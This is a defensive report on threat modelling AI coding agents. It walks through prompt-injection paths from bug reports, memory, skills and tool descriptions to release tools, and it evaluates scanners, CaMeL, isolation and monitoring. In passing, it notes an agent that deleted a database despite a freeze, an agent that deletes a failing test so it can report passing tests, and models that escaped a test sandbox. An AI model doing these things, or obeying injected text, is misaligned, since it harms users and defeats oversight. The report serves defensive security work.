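| Install a package | The agent's account on its own machine | A developer, a reporter, or the author of a skill or tool description |
| Change the code | The repository token | The same people |
| Release a new version | The deployment credential | The same people |

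In every row, the credential belongs to the company, but the last column includes strangers. The cloud host checks only the credential, so it can't distinguish the company from a stranger. Aviv and colleagues found the same weakness in a service that issues payment credentials. In their test system, the service checked which connection a request came through but not the requester's role, so a merchant could use functions reserved for the service itself.

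It also helps to record what the user has forbidden and which software enforces the ban. For Replit's agent, the entry for deleting the database would have said that the user had forbidden it during the code freeze but that no software enforced the ban.

### Trace outsiders' text to consequential actions

An agent has many inputs but only a few actions that can do serious damage, so it is quicker to start from the damage and work backwards. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) do this in *MATRA* for a personal agent built with OpenClaw. They first assess how bad losing each asset would be. They then judge how likely each loss is by drawing attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into the steps that could achieve it.

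For the coding agent, the worst outcome is probably the release of an altered product. Working backwards from it gives at least three paths:

1. A stranger's bug report enters the context, and the model calls the release tool.
2. A bug report leads the agent to save a note in its memory. A week later, the note influences a session that a developer has started for another purpose, and the model calls the release tool.
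3. A bug report recommends a package. The agent installs it, and the package's code copies the deployment credential, so the attacker can release the product without the agent.

On each path, the team looks for a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Without one, a stranger's text can reach customers.

The second path is hard to see on a diagram drawn one session at a time. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack may enter across one boundary, take hold in another part of the system and do its damage in a third. The paper therefore labels each threat with the parts it affects, the boundaries it crosses, the security properties it breaks and the kinds of agent researchers have tested it on. The last label helps readers judge the evidence, because many listed threats have never been tested on a working agent.

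### Ask what can change after approval

The company can ask about every entry on its new list what Marshall and colleagues told Microsoft's reviewers to ask about training data in 2019: "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" Changes to the three skills its own staff wrote go through code review, so somebody would notice them. Changes to the downloaded skills, the pages they link to, the remote servers' tool descriptions or a rented model might go unnoticed.

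A team that works from the wrong list may miss a threat. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of 38 MCP threats, includes tools that become malicious after approval and notes that OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications has no equivalent. This threat does fit under supply-chain vulnerabilities in OWASP's agentic list.

A person may also approve one action while the agent runs another. If the agent writes the summary shown on the approval screen, a hijacked agent can describe a release as a documentation fix. Microsoft recommends generating the summary from the tool calls, splitting combined actions into their parts before asking for approval, and requiring stricter approval for actions that are hard to undo.

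### Include failures without an attacker

STRIDE reviewers tend to imagine an adversary. A team can correct for this by asking how the same actions could happen by mistake. The coding agent might release an unfinished version because a developer wrote "ship it" about something else in the chat. It might delete a failing test to report that all tests pass.

Microsoft's 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, treats accidents as part of threat modelling and covers people's mistakes as well as the model's. Users may rely on a wrong answer or assume that a safeguard exists when it doesn't. Microsoft also advises teams to decide early what the system must never do. The coding agent could have a short list of rules, each of which software must enforce: never release without a passing test run that the agent can't edit, never delete the only copy of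 anything, and never send a credential outside the company.

### Assume that one component is already hostile

Finally, a threat model should show how far the damage could spread if a given component's supplier turned against the company. Under the rule that Aviv and colleagues use, an attacker who compromises a component gains all its permissions, and permissions from several compromised components add up. The result depends on how the components connect. For example, a hostile MCP server can affect both sides of a sale if the shopper's agent and the merchant's agent share it, but only one side if each agent has its own server.

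A threat model for an agent should record both what each component can do with its own permissions and what its text could make the agent do. The chat server's own code can read the team's messages and not much else, and the skill that formats release notes can do nothing by itself. Nearly every component looks harmless if judged only by its own permissions, but nearly all of them can reach the product through the agent.

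The practical remedy is to divide the work between agents. If a second agent formats the release notes and can only save a draft, a hostile formatting skill can produce a bad draft but can't publish it. Van hamme and colleagues also find that restricting an agent's network access and permissions limits the damage from a successful injection.

### The finished model

After these steps, the company's threat model might include the following entries.

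| Threat | Path | Consequence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a bug report | Tracker, context, release tool | Customers receive an altered product | Take the deployment credential away from the agent that reads reports |
| Instructions saved to memory | Bug report, memory, a later session | The same, with a delay | Record the source of every note and delete notes that come from outsiders |
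| Hostile text in a downloaded skill | Skill, context, any permitted tool | Leaked credential or altered code | Keep a reviewed copy, remove links to outside pages, drop skills nobody needs |
| Changed tool description | Remote server, context, another server's tool | Misdirected messages or releases | Compare each description with the approved version and stop if it differs |
| Malicious package | The agent's install command, the package's script | Theft of credentials on the machine | Install only approved packages, on a machine that holds no credentials |
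| Backdoored model | A trigger in any text, then a tool call | Anything the agent is able to do | Limit what the agent is able to do |
| Mistaken deletion, no attacker | Misread request, database tool | Lost customer data | Give the agent a test database and keep backups out of its reach |

These responses differ a lot in how well they work, and some make the agent less useful. The team also has to check that they are in place. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner to check this and tried it on 18 cases in their own test system. It reviewed source code, compared what different parts of the system expect, and ran live attacks on a copy. Together, the three methods detected 14 of the 18 cases, and each found something the other two missed. None detected the poisoned tool description in any run.

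### Forty components at half a percent

Some arithmetic helps in deciding which responses to pay for first. Suppose the company's list has 40 components from outside, and each has a 0.5% chance of turning hostile in a given year. If they turn independently of one another, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁴⁰ = 1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%.

These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured the yearly rate at which agents' components turn hostile. The total depends heavily on that rate. It is about 4% if the rate is 0.1% per component, and about 55% if the rate is 2%.

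Suppose also that a hostile component costs the company $2 million if it can reach the deployment credential and $200,000 if it can't. The expected yearly loss for each group is the number of components in it, times 0.005, times the loss per hostile component.

| Set-up | At least one hostile component in a year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 40 components, all able to reach the credential | 18% | $400,000 |
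| 20 components, all able to reach it | 10% | $200,000 |
| 40 components, 5 able to reach it | 18% | $85,000 |
| 40 components, none able to reach it | 18% | $40,000 |
| 20 components, none able to reach it | 10% | $20,000 |

Dropping half of the components halves the expected loss. Putting the credential out of reach leaves the 18% unchanged but cuts the loss by nine tenths. That advantage follows from the assumed tenfold difference between the two losses, and a company with other figures might do better to remove components. Cutting authority also limits the damage from bug reports and from the agent's own mistakes. The table leaves out this benefit, since neither is among the 40 components.

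The weakest assumption is that components turn hostile independently. If one person publishes all nine of the downloaded skills, a single stolen password could turn all nine hostile on the same day. In the extreme case, where all 40 components turn hostile together or not at all, the chance of any compromise in a year is only 0.5%, but a compromise would affect all 40. The average number of hostile components per year is 0.2 either way. The expected loss also stays the same if each hostile component does separate damage, but it falls if nine hostile skills do no more harm than one.

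Microsoft warns against ranking risks by multiplying impact and likelihood, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. But a correct multiplication would count those interactions. A better reason for caution is that the likelihoods are mostly guesses, and a small company may not survive a loss that looks acceptable as a yearly average. Microsoft's alternative accounts for this by using a threat's impact to decide how urgently to deal with it, and its likelihood to decide how. For example, a rare disaster might need a person to review each case, while a frequent nuisance needs an automatic control.

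### MAESTRO, OWASP's guide and Microsoft's guidance

A team doesn't have to assemble its own method. The best-known one made for agents is MAESTRO, which Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks
4. deployment and infrastructure
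5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance
7. the agent ecosystem, meaning the marketplace and applications around the agents

The reviewer goes through the threats listed for each layer and then looks for threats that cross from one layer to another.

MAESTRO's main strength is directing reviewers to parts of the system they would otherwise skip. Layer 5, for example, includes leaks of sensitive information through logs and monitoring. A reviewer who applied that layer to the coding agent would ask who keeps the recordings of its sessions, which were the source of the leaked credentials in the Cursor case.

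MAESTRO is less helpful with hostile text in components. Huang's examples of what older methods miss about supply chains are compromised pretrained models, flaws in machine-learning libraries and training data of unknown origin, which are much the same items that the older taxonomies covered. MAESTRO also has no fixed layer for tool descriptions. Aviv and colleagues, who used it for their payment study, put changes to these descriptions in layer 2, 3 or 7, depending on what the change affects.

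OWASP's *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* is organized by threat instead of by layer. A reviewer checks whether each of its fifteen threats could happen. This is quick, and the names match those in incident reports, but a list of threats doesn't show how a bug report reaches the release tool. The two approaches are easy to combine. *Overview*, part of a public playbook based on OWASP's guide to multi-agent systems, describes MAESTRO as a complement to OWASP's threat list.

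Microsoft's 2026 guidance starts from what a company wants to protect, such as users' trust and the integrity of the agent's actions. It is the best of the three on accidents and on deciding what to fix first. It gives little detail on individual components, so readers also need Microsoft's separate advice on listing prompts, plugins and tool descriptions. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a shorter summary, refers teams whose agents use tools to OWASP's guide. It also acknowledges drawbacks, including slower responses, more complicated systems and staff time for reviewing logs and approvals. One of its measures of success, whether a company learns of misuse from its own logs rather than mainly from its users, is easy to apply.

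For a single agent like the company's, the STRIDE diagram with the six additions and one pass through OWASP's list would probably cover most of the threats. MAESTRO's layers are probably worth the extra work in larger systems where several agents share infrastructure. Many companies have not yet chosen an approach. Leath and Huang (2026) write in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that the security teams they talk to have agents in production but no threat models for them, though this is an impression from conversations, not a survey result.

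### Scoring severity with AIVSS

OWASP also has a way to score the threats a team finds. The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) reached version 0.8 on March 19, 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It takes the ordinary severity score of a flaw and raises it according to how much freedom the agent has:

- uplift = (10 − *B*) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*
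- score = (*B* + uplift) × *M*

*B* is the flaw's base score, from 0 to 10, in version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. *F* is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, tools, memory and the ability to take on other identities, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 with weak protections, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones. OWASP set 0.67 as a provisional minimum because it holds that no protection fully removes the risk from an agent.

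In OWASP's supply-chain example, a state-backed attacker slips malicious code into an open-source library for building agents, and the code takes over the machine when the agent starts. *B* is 9.3 and *F* is 6.5, so the uplift is 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 0.44, and the score is 9.7.

The formula bunches scores near the top of the scale. Eight of OWASP's worked examples have base scores from 5.8 to 9.4, but their final scores all fall between 8.9 and 10. If an agent has the full rating on all ten factors, any flaw with a working demonstration, however trivial, scores at least 9.7 before protections are counted. A company whose agent has very few restrictions would find nearly every flaw marked critical, so the scores wouldn't help it decide what to fix first.

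The score also depends heavily on how a reviewer records a cut in authority. In the supply-chain example, reducing the ratings for tools and identity from 1 to 0 lowers the score only from 9.7 to 9.6, but recording the same restriction as a strong protection lowers it to 6.5. OWASP's advice on reading the scores is more useful than the scores themselves. If the uplift is large and the base score is small, OWASP advises the company to restrict the agent, because patching the flaw will make little difference. It also advises against averaging scores or reading anything into small differences within a severity band.

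AIVSS is also limited in scoring the attacks that older taxonomies lacked, because it needs a base score for a technical flaw, and a hostile sentence in a skill may not exploit one. The issue doesn't arise in OWASP's supply-chain example because the payload is code, and the factor for natural language is set at 0.

Different people seem to reach similar scores. Aviv and colleagues had eight raters assess threats from their payment study, and 111 of the 120 ratings (92.5%) fell in the same severity band as the original assessment. But they used version 0.5, which averaged the base score and the factors. One threat scored 7.2 under that version, and the same inputs give 9.4 under the newer formula, although one of the ten factors has since changed. Agreement among raters also doesn't show that higher scores correspond to more harm.

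### Whether dedicated methods find more threats

There seems to be no published test of whether teams using MAESTRO, OWASP's guide or Microsoft's guidance find more real threats to an agent than teams using STRIDE.

Aviv and colleagues come closest. After using MAESTRO to compile 48 threats to the payment protocol, they ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis, once on each of five versions of the system. It covered 19 of the 48 threats fully and 13 partly, and missed 16. Two outside annotators judged the 16 to be valid threats and not duplicates. STRIDE-GPT did best on attackers who pose as someone with authority, where it missed one threat in nine. It missed four of the ten threats in which someone manipulates what the agent believes, and four of the thirteen that involve suppliers and other sources of trust.

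This pattern fits what one would expect of STRIDE, but the test favours MAESTRO because the benchmark was the researchers' own MAESTRO list. STRIDE-GPT could match or add to that list, but MAESTRO could not miss any threat on it. STRIDE-GPT added nothing, which is mild evidence that the list was thorough. The test also compared an automatic tool with a list compiled by experts, so part of the gap may come from differences in effort rather than method. Aviv and colleagues considered testing *ASTRIDE* (2025), a version of STRIDE for agents, but could not find public materials to reproduce its analyses.

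*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested three other methods designed for AI on one company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. Two of the methods identified prompt injection, but none identified supply-chain vulnerabilities or excessive agency, the two OWASP categories closest to the gaps in the older taxonomies. A method designed for AI may therefore still miss these risks. The study covered only one system, and the seven developers who rated the methods had read a report on the results but had not used the methods themselves.

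A third kind of study scores documents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) checks 16 frameworks against a list of 193 threats to agents. OWASP's agentic work ranks first, with at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats, compared with 52.8% for MITRE's ATLAS. But OWASP gives direct and specific advice on only 14.5%. Readers can also fail to spot a threat in their own system even when a document mentions it.

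There is less evidence for STRIDE than its popularity suggests. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) reports that Microsoft had published no evidence that the standard version of STRIDE works. An earlier controlled experiment compared two versions and found no significant difference. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) gave teams a description of a home-monitoring system and measured how many threats they found and how many of those were real. It did not count the threats they missed, which is the most important measure here.

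The same study design would work for agents. Researchers could give several teams the coding agent's documentation, randomly assign each team a method, and plant known problems, such as a skill that links to an outside page. They would record the problems each team found and missed, its false alarms and the time it took. Until someone runs such a study, the evidence for the six additions consists of incidents in which answering one of these questions would have exposed the problem. Those incidents were chosen with hindsight, which would make any checklist look good.

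## How well the available controls work

Most of the responses in the company's threat model are familiar controls, such as keeping reviewed versions and narrowing permissions. Researchers have measured how well some of them work, and an attack in May 2026 showed the limits of several others.

### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a family of web-development libraries, one of which developers download 12.7 million times a week. Its maintainers had followed much of the standard advice. Their release process published to npm with temporary credentials instead of a stored token, and it issued a provenance attestation for each package. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within about six minutes, and the attestations on them were valid. SLSA (2026), the project that writes the specification for such attestations, describes three steps:

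1. One of TanStack's automated checks ran code from strangers' proposed changes with the trusted repository's privileges. The attacker proposed a change that contained malicious code.
2. That code put altered files into a cache that the release process also used.
3. When the release process next ran, the altered files copied its temporary identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish on npm.

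The second step resembles the cache attack Khan described for Cline, but this attack needed no agent. The packages stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and login keys. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), they also looked up other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malicious code. VentureBeat cites a count of 172 packages and 403 malicious versions across npm and PyPI within 48 hours.

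### Why a valid attestation doesn't show good intent

The attestations on the TanStack packages correctly named the platform that built them, the repository and the release process. A customer who checked that the packages came from the expected builder would have accepted them. A build platform can record what code ran on it, but not whether the maintainers intended that code to run.

SLSA says that the packages reached only its Build Level 2, because npm's built-in attestations go no higher. Several reports, including VentureBeat's, said that the packages had reached Level 3. At Level 2, an impostor can't produce an attestation that names TanStack's repository. Level 3 also requires the build platform to stop one build from altering another's cache and to keep signing keys out of a build's reach.

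The SLSA project says that a Level 3 platform would have prevented this attack. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but the claim is credible because Level 3 forbids what the attacker did in the second and third steps. Level 3 would not have fixed the check that ran strangers' code. On GitHub, reaching Level 3 also requires relying on a shared release process, so customers have to trust whoever controls it.

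The current specification, version 1.2, adds a Source track, which records how a change entered the source code and whether it met the project's review rules. This could reveal that a skill in an honest author's repository was changed without review. It offers little protection if the author is hostile or the reviewer doesn't recognize a harmful sentence.

Model signing has similar limits. The publisher hashes each model file and signs the list of hashes, so anyone who downloads the model can detect a swapped or altered file. But the signature is just as valid if the publisher trained a backdoor into the model or unknowingly trained it on poisoned web pages. For ordinary software, SLSA suggests that independent parties rebuild the same source and compare the results, which could reveal a poisoned build. Like the countermeasure to Thompson's attack, this doesn't work well for models.

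### Inventories and pinned versions

A bill of materials can cover models, prompts, skills and tool descriptions as well as packages. A company can use one to check whether it has a component that others have reported as unsafe, but not whether the rest of its components are safe.

An inventory of installed packages would have revealed some, but not all, of the malicious code in the TanStack attack. Each affected package had exactly two malicious versions, so a company with an accurate inventory could have found them quickly. But those versions also fetched a helper component that ran and then deliberately reported a failed installation, so npm removed it without a trace and it would not have appeared in the inventory. An inventory made after the next update would have missed the malicious TanStack versions too, so a company also needs a history of what it installed.

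OSV advised TanStack's users to pin versions from before the attack, most of which dated from March. Anyone already pinned to those versions would have avoided the malicious ones. But pinning can also lock in a bad version, and it delays security fixes. Pinning a skill doesn't prevent changes to the text of a web page it links to, and in the Plugin4Shell case several agents didn't check that they had received the pinned version.

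A company can also wait before installing new releases. The malicious Nx packages were available for four hours, the altered Cline release for eight and the altered Claude Code extension for eleven. A one-day wait would have kept out all three, but not the altered Amazon Q release, which went unnoticed for six days. Waiting helps only if somebody else examines new releases in the meantime, and it delays urgent fixes.

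### Scanning

A scanner can show that a component matches known signs of an attack. A clean result is weaker evidence, because the scanner may miss an attack or the component may change later, as AIR's linked skill did.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 80 malicious skills and 60 presumed harmless, using alarm thresholds set on a separate group of 560 skills.

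| Scanner | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 |
| YARA, with public rules for finding malware | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a small language model | 68 | 40 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' own system | 68 | 5 |

The first two are general tools not designed for skills. YARA raised more alarms per harmless skill than per malicious one, probably because legitimate skills also download files and use passwords.

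Truong-Le and colleagues' system has an agent try out each skill in a sandbox. The agent skips dangerous actions and records what the skill requested, and language models then judge the evidence. When the models were given only the skills' contents, they caught 54 malicious skills and flagged 21 harmless ones. Adding the sandbox evidence raised the number caught to 63 and cut the false alarms to five, though a single run can miss behaviour that waits for a trigger. The comparison with Cisco's scanner is less informative, because Truong-Le and colleagues gave their own system a much larger language model.

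More than half of the skills in this test were malicious, whereas ESET put the share in public repositories at about 0.3%. At that rate, a collection of 10,000 skills would contain 30 malicious ones. If detection and false-alarm rates were the same as in the test, Cisco's default scanner would catch about 27 of them and flag nearly 5,500 harmless skills, so about one alarm in 200 would be correct. Truong-Le and colleagues' system would catch about 25 and flag around 830 harmless skills, so one alarm in 34 would be correct. The true share of malicious skills may be lower. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and found 82 with a concealed malicious payload, about one in 1,650, although its detector may have missed others.

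Scanners also disagree. *Context Matters* (2026) compared the verdicts of five scanners on 27,111 skills. Only 33 skills received flags from all five scanners, while 1,629 received flags from exactly two. A marketplace that blocks a skill after a single flag will therefore block many more skills than a marketplace that requires scanners to agree, but these figures don't show which policy would be more accurate.

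### Narrow and short-lived credentials

TanStack's release process had no permanent npm token, so the attacker stole a temporary one and used it immediately. According to InfoQ (2026), developers warned that a hijacked release process can create such credentials for every package tied to its repository.

Giving a credential a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use it. This would probably have helped Cline, whose exposed token still worked eight days after the developers tried to revoke it. Giving a credential a narrow scope limits what a thief or a misled agent can do with it, and would have prevented the leak in the GitHub demonstration. Neither measure stops an agent from misusing a permission it needs for its job.

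### Isolation

Isolation limits a compromised component to what it has permission to reach, as long as the barrier holds. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment through a flaw in the package-download software, their only permitted way out.

Alhindi (2026) tested a stricter barrier in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*. seL4 is the core of an operating system and has only about 10,000 lines of code. Researchers have proved that, in certain configurations, it keeps programs apart as specified. Alhindi ran each agent and each tool in its own compartment. An agent can use a tool only if it holds an unforgeable reference to that tool, the remedy Hardy proposed in 1988.

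In Alhindi's example, a team of agents pays a firm's suppliers. The agent that reads suppliers' emails can use only the inbox, so an emailed instruction can't make it pay anyone. A second agent approves payments and a third makes them, and neither can do the other's job.

This design cut successful attacks from 48% to 7% on AgentDojo, a public set of prompt-injection tests, with no significant loss in completed tasks. seL4 still blocked 73% of attacks when the attacker controlled the agent's own code. The restrictions don't depend on the model, but Alhindi used gpt-4o-mini, an old model, so well under 48% of attacks would probably succeed against newer ones without this design.

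But seL4 checks only whether an agent is allowed to use a tool, not whether a particular use makes sense. The approval agent can still approve a false invoice, and agents can pass hostile text to one another over permitted links. Alhindi's design also fixes every tool and link before the system starts, so it suits an accounts office better than a coding agent that finds new components as it works.

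Another reason skills are difficult to isolate is that they don't have to declare, in any binding way, which resources they need, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. A company may put a skill in a sandbox but can't easily tell whether the sandbox is strict enough. ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI shut down in 2024, did have to list their permitted operations and pass a review before publication.

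### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to stop outside text from choosing an agent's actions. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it divides the work between two models:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but none of the emails, web pages or other outside content, and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
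3. When the program needs something from outside text, such as a date in an email, a second model reads the text. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and checks the labels against a set of rules before each tool call. A rule might forbid sending private data to an outside address.

Instructions hidden in an email can change a value but can't add a tool call to the program. A changed value can still do harm, for example by sending a payment to the wrong recipient, which is why the last step has its rules.

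*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later found a larger drop in task completion. It tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which one agent divides the work among four specialists. With CaMeL on every agent, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points. This is partly because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any results. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format to get reasonable performance.

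In a separate security test, on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, CaMeL cut the average rate of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The benefit varied a lot between models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. With a model like GPT-5.5, this test can show CaMeL's drawbacks but not its benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model, so a structural defence may still be worth having.

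In every attack that still succeeded, one agent handled hostile text safely as data, then copied it into a message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents send instructions and data separately. No attack succeeded after this change, but the task completion rate fell by another 3.2 points on average.

CaMeL offers much less protection against hostile components. Its planning model treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description can influence the program from the start. A poisoned skill would cause the same problem, because the planning model must read the skill's instructions to use it. The design also fits the company's coding agent poorly, since the steps for fixing a bug usually depend on the contents of the bug report.

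### Human approval and monitoring

Users can approve a request as it appears on the screen without understanding it, and red teams have often found approval unreliable. One approval can also cover far more than a user expects. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers ran working ransomware through a skill. Once the user had approved the skill, it could change files, download code and connect to the internet without further approval.

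Monitoring can detect an attack that other controls missed, though often only after some damage. Uber's agent-monitoring system caught two thirds of the attacks in its developers' benchmark without a false alarm, but it was much less precise in real use. Real sessions can involve large codebases, and the system sends doubtful cases to a person. Li and colleagues report that Uber's analysts judged 49% of its alerts to be false. Another 17% were correct but harmless, mostly because Uber's own security testers had triggered them. The remaining 34% were real problems, most often exposed credentials. These figures can't show how many real attacks the system missed.

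In the benchmark, it caught all five attempts to get around security controls but only one of five abuses of permissions. Sending every session straight to the slower, more careful stage of analysis raised the share of attacks caught from 67% to about 80%, but caused two false alarms and cost 29% more.

The system collects its data once an hour, so credentials had often left the company before anyone saw an alert. Uber therefore added a simple filter that blocks prompts containing recognizable passwords or keys. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real. The filter works because many credentials follow a fixed pattern, unlike hostile instructions.

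Simple checks can also help detect attacks on release systems. Both of the TanStack release runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, and according to SLSA, an alert for failed runs that still published packages would have revealed the attack within minutes. TanStack instead learned of it from outside researchers, according to InfoQ.

Logs also help establish how far an attack got. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) concludes that the attacker reached only the company's GitHub environment and no customer production systems. Grafana Labs then gave the security company Mandiant access to its logs for an independent audit.

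### Official guidance and legal duties

Much of the official advice on agents is voluntary, so private companies generally have to follow it only if a contract or law requires it. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its standard catalogue of security controls to single agents and to teams of agents. Earlier that year, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published guidance on protecting AI data, which recommends tracking where data comes from and using digital signatures. The NSA's 2026 guidance on MCP covers the connections between agents and tools.

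The EU has binding rules, but they apply to different companies and different events. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and hardware products sold in the EU to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents affecting their products. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

Pustozerova and colleagues set out the relevant duties under the EU's AI Act. Article 73, on serious incidents, has applied to providers of high-risk AI systems since August 2, 2026, but later amendments postponed the main requirements for such systems, including the logging rules, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

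| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU | Reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Reports of serious incidents that cause harm |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Reports of serious incidents to the AI Office |
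| AI Act, logging rules (postponed) | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Logs kept for at least six months |
| NIST, CISA and NSA guidance | Private companies only through a contract or another law | Recommended controls |

If a company sells its product in the EU and its coding agent releases a version with malicious code, the Cyber Resilience Act probably requires a report. Article 73 of the AI Act probably doesn't apply, because a tool for fixing bugs isn't normally a high-risk system. Even for high-risk systems, the duty to report under Article 73 depends on harm rather than compromise. Pustozerova and colleagues note that flaws such as EchoLeak fall outside it unless they cause the kinds of harm that the AI Act lists.

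### Why incident reports fit agents poorly

In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues published a study, with input from 23 experts, on what a report about a compromised agent should contain. An ordinary report on one flaw can miss a failure that builds up over many steps, and the text that misled the agent may have been in its context only briefly. The study therefore recommends keeping the full context, records of memory changes and every tool call in a form that reveals any tampering.

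An incident report also needs to record which tools the agent had and which it used, its intended and actual levels of autonomy, and whose identity it used for each call. Otherwise an investigator can't easily tell whether a tool was malicious or a misled agent misused a legitimate one. In a multi-agent system, the components may cause an incident together even though each works as designed.

The AI Act's logging rules don't specifically require records of tool calls, memory changes or delegated tasks. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short if an attacker plants instructions gradually and nobody notices for a long time. In the example above, the company might already have deleted the logs showing which bug report led to a harmful note in its agent's memory.

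Keeping and sharing more information also creates risks. Full logs can contain trade secrets and personal data, and an attacker might cause an incident to force a company to disclose them. A compromised agent could also alter its own logs. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend deciding separately what a company stores as evidence and what it discloses, and they suggest using standard categories instead of free text. Companies may also avoid reporting incidents because they fear punishment or the loss of secrets. EU aviation rules offer a possible model, combining mandatory reporting with the removal of identifying details and protection for people who report.
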